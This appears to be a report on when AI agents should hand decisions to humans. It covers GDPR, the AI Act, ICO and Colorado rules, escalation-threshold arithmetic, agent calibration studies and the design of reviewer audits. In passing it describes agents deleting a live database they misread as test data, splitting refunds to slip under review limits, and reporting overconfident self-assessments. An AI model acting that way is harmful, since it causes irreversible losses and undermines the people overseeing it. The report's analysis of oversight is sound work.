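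A firm can't limit review to wrong decisions, because it doesn't know beforehand which ones are wrong. The ICO's draft guidance, *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection*, gives the example of a firm that screens 20,000 applications with software that is 99.9% accurate. If every mistake is a wrongful rejection, the software rejects about 20 suitable candidates. The ICO lets the firm treat this error rate as acceptable, provided that each of the 20 can challenge the decision. The firm can't tell who the 20 are, so in practice it has to offer a challenge to everyone it rejects, including people whose challenge will fail.

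Suppose a manager asks an IT agent to free up storage. The agent finds a database labelled "old test", which contains the company's current orders, and prepares to delete it. The laws in the table don't apply, because the deletion isn't a decision about a person. If the database includes customers' names, the GDPR requires the company to protect the data and be able to restore it, but it doesn't require anyone to approve the deletion.

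Good practice would stop the agent here, because the loss could be large and permanent. For irreversible actions, Nannini and colleagues call for confirmation prompts, undo functions where feasible, and limits that the deployer can adjust. They also suggest that software trace which of the agent's planned steps depend on the one awaiting approval, and let the agent continue with the others. The IT agent could keep compressing old log files while an engineer checked the database, but it couldn't give the database's disk space to another system. They are writing about the AI Act's requirements, but the method would suit this agent equally well.

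If the database held the 400 job applications instead, deleting it could end every applicant's chances. Even then, probably no law on automated decisions would require a person to approve the deletion.

Both the law and good practice call for human involvement in a dismissal. Suppose an agent that monitors a call centre proposes to dismiss a worker, send the letter and close the worker's login. Losing a job is a significant effect under Article 22. From July 2027, a Californian employer that relies primarily on the agent will also need someone to corroborate its output. The company has its own reasons to require approval before the agent acts, since it can't unsend the letter and the worker may sue.

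The law requires more of the manager who gives approval than the company's own standard does. To protect the company, the manager mainly needs to check that the agent has the right worker, letter and date. To meet the legal standard, the manager must also examine why the agent chose this worker, for instance by asking whether the low call numbers coincided with approved leave. This review must happen before the agent closes the worker's login, because closing it in effect suspends the worker, even if the letter is still awaiting approval.

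When an agent moves a team meeting from Tuesday to Wednesday, neither standard calls for human involvement. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), also a draft, gives the similar example of an organisation using AI to summarise a meeting, which in most cases is unlikely to have a legal or similarly significant effect on anyone. Colleagues can see a calendar change and reverse it in seconds, and an approval prompt would only take up attention the manager needs for dismissals. This depends on the meeting, though, because an agent could use the same calendar function to move a disciplinary hearing to a day when the worker can't attend.

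### Which step is the decision?

Each of these cases concerns one proposal, but an agent often reaches a result through many steps. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, divides the work into understanding the job's requirements, building candidate profiles, finding possible matches, filtering them by policy, re-ranking them, judging the evidence and acting. Real systems often merge several of these stages, which makes it harder to tell at which stage an applicant lost their chance at the job.

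Suppose the hiring agent ranks all 400 applicants and shows the recruiter only the top 60. The recruiter reads these applications carefully, rejects 20 and invites the other 40. No person has seen the remaining 340 applications, although the oversight looks excellent on paper because the recruiter overruled a third of the agent's suggestions. If the agent ranked an applicant 61st because it left two years abroad out of their summary, the recruiter has no chance to notice.

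*Transparency as Answerability* (2026) models this kind of hiring process and finds that the ranking threshold limits what people can decide, because candidates below it are rejected "on AI judgment alone". The ranking also influences decisions about candidates above the threshold, since people can accept the order without effort but must open each candidate's full assessment to depart from it.

Legal scholars recognised the problem before companies used agents for hiring. Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, described five complications in applying Article 22 to decisions with several stages. One is determining which stage counts as the decision. Another is that an organisation may usually involve people adequately but automate the outcome for some of those affected. They also point out that an early automated step can rule out outcomes that a person later appears to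 decide.

Courts and regulators have partly resolved this. Since the SCHUFA ruling, an early score can itself count as the decision if a later decision draws strongly on it. The ICO says meaningful human involvement must cover every candidate, not just those with high scores, and that one hiring process can include both human and automated decisions. On this view, the recruiter decided 60 cases and the agent decided 340.

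As a practical test, the employer can find the point after which nobody would normally reconsider each applicant. That point is the ranking cut-off for the 340 applicants and the recruiter's refusal for the 20. Requiring a person to approve the rejection emails comes too late for both groups, unless that person reopens the applications.

The test can't extend to every search. If an agent searches 50,000 public CVs and contacts 100 people, it has passed over the other 49,900, most of whom never wanted the job. It would be hard to argue that each of them has suffered anything comparable to a rejection.

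The ICO warns that a chain of agents can also carry one agent's false but plausible information through the stages of a decision. For example, one agent misreads a date and records "no recent experience", a second ranks the applicant 212th, and a third drafts the rejection email. The record, ranking and email are consistent with each other, so a reviewer has to go back to the application to find the mistake. Splitting the work among specialised agents may improve accuracy, but the ICO says it can also make it much harder to understand how and where the system makes decisions.

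Baum and Laux suggest asking whether a reviewer at the end of such a chain could have formed the same judgement by independent means. A recruiter who has the application could, but one who has only the agent's record sees the applicant as the agent described them, even if the recruiter has full authority to disagree.

Regulators are still working out what employers should record about these chains. In October 2026 the ICO opened a call for evidence on agents, which closed on 20 November. *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the ICO asked, among other things, for evidence on how logging can support compliant decisions made in several stages. The answers will shape the ICO's guidance and a statutory code on AI and automated decisions.

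Spain's data protection authority has already issued guidance on AI agents, including when their actions count as automated decisions. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* reports that the authority, like the ICO, holds the deploying organisation responsible for what the agent does. An employer that puts its reviewer at the wrong step is therefore still responsible for the agent's actions.

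### Good oversight and token approval

Baum and Laux argue that well-run supervision under Article 14 may protect people better than a perfunctory human step under Article 22. They start from the wording of Article 22, which restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing and so suggests that a person must be a necessary link in the process. A recruiter at an approval gate is such a link, even if they click "approve" without thinking. Article 14 requires effective oversight, which Baum and Laux take to mean that someone has prepared for the role, consciously monitors the system and can intervene to reduce its risks substantially.

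In the work-permit example, a recruiter who clicks through the agent's rejections approves every one, but an overseer who only watches the count of rejection reasons could stop the agent early.

This comparison, though, assumes that people approve decisions carelessly under Article 22 and intervene effectively under Article 14. Courts and regulators already refuse to treat token approval as human involvement, as an Amsterdam court did in a case against Uber, so Article 22 is stronger in practice than its wording suggests. A careful recruiter who reviews each decision could also find the one summary with two years missing, which an overseer watching totals would never notice. Baum and Laux claim only that Article 14 "may" protect people better, and they accept that it is difficult to say how much risk reduction is enough.

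Article 14's effect also depends on how employers apply it. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the AI Act puts only minimal obligations on deployers to carry out the oversight measures that providers specify. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), until the article starts to apply to hiring software in December 2027, contracts will determine whether a system's human fallback is real, if anything does.

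Even with excellent oversight under Article 14, applicants depend on someone else to notice a mistake. The AI Act lets affected people complain to market surveillance authorities and obtain explanations of decisions that significantly affect their rights (*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, 2025). A complaint might lead an authority to make the vendor repair the agent, and an explanation might reveal the mistake, but neither obliges the employer to reconsider the rejection. The GDPR lets applicants demand human intervention if software rejected them under the contract or consent exception.

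That is a good reason to keep an individual right, but such rights have a poor record. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) observes that the forerunner of Article 22, which some call the "Kafka provision", was little used. The right also does not apply if a person took a meaningful part in the original decision, so employers have an incentive to exaggerate their recruiters' role. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) reports that critics say the new British rules similarly encourage token human involvement.

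An employer in the EU is bound by both articles. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that an employer can comply with the Act's oversight duties and still make what Article 22 treats as a solely automated decision. On their reading of SCHUFA, this happens when the final decision rests decisively on an earlier automated one, even if the person responsible had real power to decide otherwise. Laux co-wrote both papers, and their positions are compatible. The hiring agent could have a good stop control and a well-trained overseer, and its ranking could still determine what happened to 340 applicants.

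### What each standard misses alone

Suppose an employer relies only on its escalation threshold, and the agent makes seven mistakes in its 360 rejections. The agent passes 30 uncertain cases to the recruiter, who spends two and a half hours on them and corrects three mistakes. The other four mistaken rejections go out because the agent's confidence in them was too high to trigger escalation. In Dublin, all 330 rejections that the recruiter didn't review may also be unlawful, even though most of them were correct.

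The employer could lower the threshold to account for the applicants' losses, and the recruiter would then see more of the rejections. But the applicants still wouldn't know that an agent had assessed them or be able to answer its conclusions.

If an employer follows only the laws on significant decisions, its recruiter spends 30 hours reading all 360 applications and may well find most of the seven mistakes. Meanwhile, the agent sends everyone's files to a new supplier. Data protection law restricts such disclosures but doesn't require a person to approve each one, so no one at the employer checks the transfer first.

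These laws also don't cover harms that are small for each person. If the agent mistakenly asks all 400 applicants to re-enter their work history, and this takes 15 minutes each, they lose 100 hours in total, but no single applicant suffers a significant effect. A simple limit on bulk email would stop the agent after the first few messages.

An employer that adopts both standards may give all the reviews to the same recruiter. A recruiter who has just read 360 applications is poorly placed to judge a request to export the files, and may approve it without thinking.

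## Calculating when an agent should hand over to a person

Reviewers can't check everything an agent does, so a company needs a rule for choosing what to send them. Where the law leaves that choice to the company, the company can calculate an escalation threshold, the chance of error above which a review is worth its cost. The calculation is simple, but it requires knowing how likely the agent is to be wrong, which agents are often bad at estimating.

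### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a customer service agent pays refunds. The company can let each refund go through or have an employee check it first. The better choice depends on six quantities:

- p, the chance that the refund is wrong
- L, the loss if a wrong refund goes through
- h, the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong refund
- f, the chance that the reviewer blocks a right refund
- B, the loss from blocking a right refund
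- c, the cost of the review, including the delay

Without a review, the company loses pL on average. With a review, it always pays c. It still loses L if the refund is wrong and the reviewer misses it, which has a probability of p(1 − h). It loses B if the refund is right and the reviewer blocks it, which has a probability of (1 − p)f. The review therefore pays when

pL > c + p(1 − h)L + (1 − p)fB

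Collecting the terms that contain p gives the threshold:

p > (c + fB) / (hL + fB)

Suppose a wrong refund costs $400 and a review costs $6. The reviewer catches 70% of wrong refunds and blocks 5% of right ones, and each right refund blocked costs the company $20 in extra calls and lost goodwill. The threshold is (6 + 1) / (280 + 1), or about 2.5%.

Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 refunds in a month. Of these, 900 are routine, each with a 1% chance of error, and 100 are unusual, each with a 10% chance. If the company reviews none, it can expect to lose $7,600. If it reviews only the unusual refunds, the total falls to $5,490. If it reviews all 1,000, the total rises to $9,261, which is worse than reviewing none.

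A catch rate of 70% is a high estimate, since people in the experiments with coding and browser agents mostly caught between 39% and 65% of mistakes. If fatigue cuts h to 0.3, the threshold rises to 7 / 121, or about 5.8%. The company should then send its reviewers fewer refunds, because each review achieves less, though it would do better to find out why they are tired.

If hL is smaller than c, the threshold is above 100% and a review never pays. With these figures, that applies to any refund under about $8.60.

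*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) uses a simpler version that divides the cost of review by the cost of an error. For the refund agent, this gives 1.5%. This version treats the human's answer as correct by definition, so a company whose reviewers make mistakes would send them too many cases if it used it.

*Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) derives an equivalent rule for software that replaces an agent's answer when a checker doubts it. In one test, the checker distinguished right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, but the final results were no better than without it, and the process needed more than four times as many model calls. Detecting an error helps only if whoever receives the case can correct it.

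The formula changes if the employee takes over the whole task instead of checking a proposal. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) considers a junior agent that can pass its task to a fallible senior one. It recommends handing over when the junior's chance of success is lower than the senior's reliability by more than the cost of escalating divided by L. An employee who is right 95% of the time and costs $6 should therefore take over a $400 task if the agent's chance of failure is above 6.5%. An agent with many costly steps left should hand over sooner.

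### Whose losses count

The refund agent also refuses refunds, and for refusals the large and small losses are reversed. If the reviewer wrongly overturns a refusal, the company pays $400 that it didn't owe, so B is $400. If a wrong refusal goes through, the company may lose only $30 in complaints and goodwill, because the customer bears the main loss. With the other figures unchanged, the company would review a refusal only if the chance that it was wrong was above 26 / 41, or about 63%.

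If the company also counts the customer's $400, L becomes $430 and the threshold falls to about 8%. The formula works with either figure, so a manager has to decide whose losses to include before anyone uses it.

L should also be an average that includes rare disasters. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are benign but some are catastrophic. Suppose 99 of every 100 wrong refunds cost $100, and the other costs $30,100 because the agent refunds an entire corporate account. The average is $400. A company that used the typical loss of $100 would set its threshold at nearly 10%, about four times too high.

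### Losses too large for a threshold

Suppose the same agent can also make payments of $50,000. With h back at 0.7 and the other figures unchanged, the threshold is about 0.02%, or one error in 5,000 payments.

No company could reliably tell whether a particular payment was above or below that line. By the statistical rule of three, it would have to check 15,000 similar payments and find no errors to be reasonably confident that the error rate was below 0.02%. The agent's own estimate can't replace this check, because it can easily be wrong by several percentage points.

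This category therefore needs a mandatory gate, where a person checks every payment. If the agent makes 40 payments a month, the gate costs about $280. The reviewer still misses 30% of the errors, so a limit on the size of each payment remains useful.

### Estimating the chance of error

A threshold needs estimates that are calibrated, meaning that actions given a 90% chance of success succeed about 90% of the time. The estimates should also discriminate, meaning that successful actions get higher scores than failures.

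The easiest method is to ask the agent how confident it is. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, 2026) had coding agents attempt 100 difficult programming tasks, then asked the same models to estimate whether the finished work was correct. Sánchez (*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, 2026) tested newer models on 41 questions about financial documents, three times each, with the evidence hidden among irrelevant files.

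| Model | Task | Average stated confidence | Actually right | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Programming | 73% | 35% | Kaddour and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Programming | 77% | 22% | Kaddour and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Programming | 61% | 27% | Kaddour and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6-sol | Documents, answers with confidence of 90% or more | 98% | 81% | Sánchez |
| Claude Fable 5 | Documents, answers with confidence of 90% or more | 94% | 89% | Sánchez |

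Sánchez later found that the grading software had marked some correct answers wrong, so the last two gaps may be smaller than they look. But even a modest gap matters. A refund agent with GPT-5.6-sol's record would report an error chance of about 2%, just under the 2.5% threshold, so its refunds would go through unchecked even though its real error rate would be about 19%.

Models do better on single questions. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 7 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5, and 5 points for a human tester. The models' gap is still almost three times the refund threshold.

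A company can correct an agent's overconfidence by comparing its past estimates with results and adjusting new ones. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this reduced the average gap between estimates and results from 42 points to 1. But the adjustment doesn't change how the estimates rank the tasks, and the model's estimates had been only slightly better than chance at separating good work from bad. After the correction, most tasks would get an estimate near 35%, so a threshold would send nearly all of them to a person or nearly none.

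*Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026) describes this outcome in practice. Five models were about equally confident in their right and wrong decisions, and tuning an escalation rule that used only confidence didn't change any model's actions.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that calibration had improved noticeably. Discrimination had generally improved on customer service tasks but not on more open-ended ones. In the customer service tests, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, so a company with a refund agent can't assume that the agent's errors will be rare.

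Training can also make an agent's confidence more accurate. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small agent to match its confidence to the eventual result of a task, which reduced the average gap between the two from 42 points to under 12. The agent learned to recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, which a reviewer of routine refunds would most want to know.

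Another approach is to run the agent several times and see whether it does the same thing each time. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) found that agents were right 82–87% of the time on questions where their runs followed at most two different paths, and 41–65% on questions where the runs followed four or more.

Agreement can also mean that the agent makes the same mistake every time. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, asked GPT-4.1, an older model, the same hard science questions 50 times each. Where at least 80% of its answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Sánchez found that models from different companies tended to fail on the same questions, so comparing their answers helps less than one might hope. A company that runs an agent several times to check for agreement also has to keep the extra runs from sending emails or paying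 refunds.

A separate checker often detects errors better than the agent's own confidence does. *Pinocchio* (2026) describes one that estimates the chance that a response is correct and holds the response for a person if that chance is too low. On a measure of how well each method finds errors, where 1 is perfect, the checker scored 0.87 and the models' stated confidence scored 0.58. In some cases a model reported 100% confidence in a wrong answer, and the checker gave that answer less than a 1% chance of being right.

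When Kaddour and colleagues told a checker to look for bugs instead of asking it whether the work was correct, its overconfidence fell by up to 15 points. Claude and Gemini also seemed to get better at separating good work from bad, though the sample was too small to be sure.

Finally, a company can estimate p from its own records by grouping refunds by type and amount, having employees check a random sample from each group, and using the error rate as p. The sample must include refunds that the agent was sure about, or the company will miss the agent's confident mistakes. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) recommends setting thresholds on some cases and testing them on others. If a category has no threshold yet, its cases should go to a person.

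Small trials can easily mislead because they may contain too few errors to show whether review helps. If 2% of refunds are wrong, for example, a trial of 200 contains only about four errors. One of Sethi's comparisons was too small because the checker could have corrected at most four errors and the statistical test needed six.

For a refund agent, audited error rates are the best starting point, and a checker can then pick out unusual cases within each group. The company should also apply the threshold in separate software, which can compare two numbers reliably. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju let models decide whether to escalate, GPT-5-mini tended to act once it was about 53% likely to be right, whereas GPT-5-nano waited until about 91%. Telling GPT-5-mini the relative costs and giving it more time to reason raised its share of correct choices from 65% to 87%, which still left 13% wrong.

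### Where the method comes from

The idea is much older than AI agents. In 1970 C. K. Chow analysed when a system that recognises patterns, such as printed characters, should decline to classify an input. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out a version in which an error carries a penalty of 1 and declining carries a fixed penalty. If the penalty for declining is 0.2, the system should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. It should answer whether its true chance of being right is 88% or 96%, so a company needs accurate estimates mainly near its threshold.

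Chow assumed that the system knew the true probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates contain significant errors, and that later researchers proposed separate thresholds for different classes of data. The refund company similarly calculates a threshold for each group.

Chow's fixed cost also doesn't account for how good the person is at the task. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) presents a way to train a model to choose between answering and deferring to a particular expert. Such a model might keep a difficult case if the expert would be even more likely to get it wrong. In the refund formula, h and f serve this purpose, provided the company measures them for each kind of case.

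### Legal categories come first

Adding a possible fine to L does not make the formula account for the law, because the formula multiplies L by p, the chance that the decision is wrong. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a solely automated refusal can be unlawful even if it is correct. If a refusal is certainly right, p is zero, so a company using the formula would never review it, however large the fine.

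The company should sort actions by category before it calculates a handover threshold. If the law requires a person to take part before an action takes effect, as it does when a platform suspends a courier, every action in that category goes to a person. The threshold applies only to actions in the other categories.

Draft guidance in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) distinguishes making a decision from simply applying a rule that a human has already set. A refund agent is probably applying a rule if it only checks whether the purchase was less than 30 days ago, but it is making a decision about a person if it judges whether the customer looks dishonest. That decision will rarely be significant if the refund is small.

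The most common error is to use a threshold in a category where the law requires a person every time. Suppose a Dublin lender's agent proposes approving 700 loan applications and refusing 300. The lender sends the 100 least certain cases, 40 proposed approvals and 60 proposed refusals, to an employee, who reviews them carefully. The agent refuses the other 240 people without any human involvement, which breaches Article 22 unless an exception applies.

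Checking a random sample of the 240 would not solve the problem. The ICO's draft says that ad hoc spot checks aren't sufficient, because some decisions won't be checked. Spot checks are a good way to estimate p, but they don't make the unchecked refusals human decisions.

In London, the lender could lawfully let software refuse all 240 if it met the conditions for automated decisions and gave each person the required safeguards. It could still use a threshold to choose which refusals an employee should see beforehand.

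Confidence scores are still useful when a person reviews every case. The data protection authority of Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM), a financial free zone, suggests in *Data Subject Rights* that the reviewer should contribute more to the decision when the score is relatively low. The lender could set aside more time for refusals with low scores, provided that the reviewer also properly considers those with high scores.

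### Approving automatically and reviewing every refusal

The lender could instead let the agent approve loans and send all 300 proposed refusals to an employee. This is a good remedy for the error above because nobody is refused by software alone, and the employee reads 300 files instead of 1,000. The lender can still apply its own threshold to the approvals, since it loses money on bad loans.

It doesn't remove every legal doubt, because an approval can be a significant decision too. The ICO's examples of decisions with a legal effect include both approving and refusing access to a public service, benefit or licence. In the EU, an automatic approval with such an effect would need one of the three exceptions in Article 22 and the safeguards.

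In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, Binns and Veale ask whether a decision's significance depends on the effects it could have had or only on those it did have. If potential effects count, the 700 approvals are significant, because the same process could have refused those applicants. Otherwise, some of the approvals may fall outside the rule. The courts may not settle this soon, because few borrowers will complain about being approved.

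"Approval" should also mean that applicants get everything they asked for. If someone applies for €10,000 and the agent offers €4,000 at a higher interest rate, the lender should treat the offer as a refusal and send it to the employee.

Choosing who gets a quick approval and who waits can also be unfair. The UK Home Office once used software to sort visa applications, and argued that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". According to *When is a decision automated?*, the Home Office agreed to stop using the tool in August 2020, before a court heard a challenge. If the lender's agent sends applicants from one ethnic group to the slower queue more often, human review of the refusals won't necessarily protect the lender from a discrimination claim.

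The remedy works less well when applicants compete for a limited number of places. Suppose an employer has 40 interview slots and lets its hiring agent fill them all automatically. A recruiter who then carefully reads all 360 proposed rejections will have no interviews left to offer. The employer would have to keep some slots open until the recruiter had finished, or have the recruiter decide on the invitations as well.

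### Small actions that add up

A threshold for single actions can miss a large loss made up of small ones. Suppose the refund agent gives customers an $8 credit when a delivery is late. No single credit is worth a $6 review. But if a fault makes the agent credit 5,000 customers whose deliveries were on time, the company loses $40,000.

If the company treats the 5,000 credits as one action, L is $40,000 and the threshold falls to about 0.025%. It should therefore have a person check the batch, even though checking each credit would be wasteful.

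The agent may issue credits one at a time, so software has to keep a running total. If the agent normally gives 60 credits a day, the company could hold any credits after the 120th until someone has looked at the pattern. It could then lose at most $960 in a day before a person stepped in. The company also needs a limit for each customer, because an agent could otherwise pay a $400 refund as 50 credits of $8 and never reach the threshold.

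Errors accumulate within a single task as well. If an agent makes 100 changes to a customer database and each has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, the risk of each change is well below a 2.5% threshold. But if the errors are independent, the chance that at least one change is wrong is 39%. The company should estimate the risk for the whole task and put the review before the first step it can't undo.

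Small decisions about one person can also add up to a significant effect. One of the ICO's examples of a significant automated decision is setting a factory worker's rate of pay for each shift. An agent that reduces a courier's hours by 2% a week cuts them by 18% over ten weeks. The company should add up the effects on each worker and send the next reduction to a person before the total becomes serious, even if that week's change is small.

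### Resetting thresholds when the model changes

An error rate measured on one model may not apply to the next version. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that updates can raise average accuracy while the new model fails on some cases that the old one got right. No single signal, including the new model's confidence, reliably predicted which cases these would be. For example, a refund agent's overall error rate might fall from 2% to 1.5% while its error rate on foreign-currency refunds rises from 1% to 8%. The company would notice the rise only if it measured each type of refund separately.

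Updating the checker can cause the same trouble. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) compared old and new versions of AI models that grade other models' work. In all three series of open-weight models it tested, the old and new versions agreed less with each other on how to rank answers than repeated runs of the same version did. Moving the pass mark can correct for a checker that has become stricter, but not for one that now prefers different answers.

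*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent when its model version changes and reinstating it only after it passes new tests. This seems excessive for an agent that books meetings. For the refund agent, a less drastic option is to keep the same model version where the vendor allows it and, after each update, send every refund to a person until the company has enough results. If the first 120 refunds in a group contain no errors, the company can be reasonably confident that the group's error rate is below 2.5%. For the $50,000 payments, the mandatory gate stays in place.

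New instructions can also change an agent's error rate. Rabanser and colleagues found that many models' results were sensitive to the task's wording, even when the meaning stayed the same. A manager who rewrites the refund agent's instructions should therefore repeat the tests.

The company should also measure its reviewers again, because they may become less alert when a better model gives them fewer mistakes to find. If h has dropped from 0.7 to 0.3 and the threshold is still 2.5%, the company will keep reviewing refunds with a 3% or 4% chance of error, even though those reviews now cost more than they save.

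## Building a review step that meets both standards

Once an employer has decided which of its agent's actions must wait for a person, it has to give that person a task they can do well. The laws that apply to the hiring agent in Dublin, London, Los Angeles and Denver contain little about what the recruiter's screen should show. But if the screen is badly designed, even a competent recruiter with full authority may just click "approve".

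### The reviewer's task, in order

The recruiter should see the application first, next to the job requirements. The agent's summary can follow, with a link from each statement to the passage that supports it and a note of anything the agent couldn't open. The software can also highlight the parts of the application that the summary leaves out, such as two years of work abroad.

The screen should also show what approval will set off. One click might send the email, close the applicant's record and release an interview slot.

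The review screen should also show warnings about the agent's weak points. From 1 January 2027, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires vendors to tell employers about a system's known limitations and notify them of material updates. A warning that the agent often misreads foreign degrees is more useful next to a foreign degree than in a manual.

Before seeing the agent's mark, the recruiter should record their own view ("invite", "reject" or "unsure") and one reason for it. Mitchell and colleagues call this step against over-reliance "pre-commitment". If the recruiter and the agent disagree, the recruiter makes the final choice and explains it.

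None of the four places requires this order, though Colorado considered rewarding it. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) included two tests of influence. The department later rejected the one that listed a judgement recorded before the output was available as evidence against influence. Under the test it chose, a recorded first view can still help to show independent analysis, but it doesn't by itself take a Denver employer outside the law.

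Recording recruiters' first views also lets the employer measure how often they switch to the agent's view. If recruiters initially disagree with the agent about 120 applicants and then adopt its view on 110 of them, either the agent is usually right or the recruiters are deferring to it. A senior colleague can review the 110 files to find out which.

To set the time allowed, the employer can time a few experienced recruiters as they carefully read a sample of files. It can use the average to work out how many staff it needs, but shouldn't make that average a target for each file, because a career changer's application may take 15 minutes. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend compulsory breaks.

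The software must not undermine a reviewer's authority to overrule the AI. If accepting a rejection takes one click and refusing it takes a written explanation, tired recruiters will accept. The software should ask for a short reason either way. In 2019 the ICO advised that reviewers should be confident they won't be penalised for overriding an AI system, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). Mitchell and colleagues would also keep anyone who benefits from an approval out of the reviewer's role, so a recruiter whose bonus depends on filling vacancies quickly is a poor choice.

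The Colorado Department of Law's August draft contains a reasonable syllabus for training reviewers. It covers accurate and objective decision-making, the information the software uses, and enough of the subject to recognise when more evidence would help. The employer's own past mistakes would also make good teaching material.

If nobody answers an approval request, the agent should do nothing. A rejection that has waited two working days can pass to another recruiter, but the agent should never send it just because nobody reviewed it in time. Appeals need a different default, because doing nothing leaves the applicant rejected. An unanswered appeal should go to a manager well before the legal deadline, and the employer should hold an interview slot in the meantime if it can.

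### Hearing the applicant and undoing the rejection

Applicants can point out a mistake only if they know what to dispute. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on the Colorado rules by the graduate student Kerry Thornhill, gives an example. An applicant who learns only that the employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate, but one who learns that the record shows four months of relevant experience when the job requires twelve can question the record, how the employer applied the requirement, or the inference it drew.

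Thornhill also distinguishes the factors behind the software's output from the employer's reasons for acting on it. The agent might score an applicant 62 because of a short work history, but the employer still has to explain why 62 wasn't enough.

Under the August draft, applicants must be able to explain why they want a review, identify the information they dispute and add evidence. The employer could use the same form in all four places. The reviewer should read the applicant's statement before the agent's conclusion, and phone the applicant if something is unclear. Besides the reasons, the draft requires the reply to give the result, the type of review and the factors considered.

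A reversal then has to reach everything that followed from the mistake. For the applicant with two missing years, the employer should:

1. correct the summary and remove the "unsuitable" mark;
2. repeat any ranking that used them;
3. tell the applicant that the rejection no longer stands, and offer an interview;
4. correct the record with anyone who received it, such as an outside recruitment agency;
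5. search other applicants' files for the same mistake.

When an applicant corrects their data and asks for reconsideration, the August draft requires the employer to carry out the decision process again, which is something like the second step. The GDPR requires part of the fourth step, because organisations must pass corrections on to recipients of the data unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

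The third step works only if an interview slot is still available. An employer with 40 slots could keep two open until the appeal deadline.

### Testing whether the review is real

The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. A written procedure therefore isn't enough, and the employer should test what its reviewers do.

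The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of the agent's proposals that reviewers reverse. It is also easy to misread. At a larger employer, the agent proposes 2,000 rejections a week and the reviewers reverse four, or 0.2%. Two very different situations could produce that figure:

| | Good agent, alert reviewers | Poor agent, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken rejections | 5 | 40 |
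| Share that reviewers catch | 80% | 10% |
| Rejections reversed | 4 | 4 |
| Mistaken rejections sent out | 1 | 36 |
| Planted errors caught, out of 50 | 40 | 5 |

Without planted errors, the employer sees only the four reversals. It can plant an error by taking an old application that two senior recruiters agree deserved an interview, changing the identifying details, and attaching a summary that leaves out a qualification. The employer knows the right answer, so it can measure how often reviewers reach it.

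Dividing the number of real reversals by the catch rate gives an estimate of the number of real mistakes. The estimate is 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5 for the alert team and 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 for the inattentive one. The calculation assumes that all four reversals were justified and that the planted errors are about as hard to find as real ones.

Fifty planted errors are enough to distinguish these teams. Catching 40 is consistent with a true catch rate of roughly 67% to 89%, while catching five is consistent with roughly 4% to 21%. If the employer planted only ten errors and reviewers caught eight, the true rate could be from about 49% to 94%. Fifty errors shared among eight recruiters also leave only about six each, too few to judge any one recruiter. The four real reversals are also few, so the employer should combine several weeks of data before relying on the estimate.

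The planted files must stay out of the live mail system and the hiring statistics. They should resemble mistakes that appeals and audits have already uncovered, because glaring errors are easier for reviewers to find. Even then, the files can't measure how well reviewers catch kinds of mistakes nobody has thought of. Reviewing 50 planted files a week takes five hours at six minutes each.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses a planted error could be given a break, a different task or retraining, but they don't report how much such tests improve oversight of agents. They also warn that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may start to focus on what is measured and neglect the rest of the job. The employer should tell recruiters that it plants errors, and use the results to adjust workloads and training, not pay.

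Review times are most useful for finding the worst cases. A recruiter who averages six minutes may be spending 12 minutes on half the files and a few seconds on the rest. The employer should look at the spread of times, whether recruiters opened the application, and whether complicated files took longer. Mitchell and colleagues treat falling review times with an unchanged approval rate as a possible sign that reviewers are paying less attention, though recruiters also get faster with experience. A compulsory minimum review time would mostly lead recruiters to leave files open while they do something else.

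Agreement between reviewers needs similar care. In one possible test, two recruiters independently read the same 100 files. Each rejects 95 and invites five, and they agree on 92 files. That sounds reassuring, but only one applicant receives an invitation from both. Two people who each rejected 95% of files at random would agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). A standard measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

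(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here it gives (0.92 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.16, which is only slightly better than chance. The recruiters may be careless, or the job advert may be vague about what counts as relevant experience. If the advert is vague, the employer should fix the criteria before retraining anyone.

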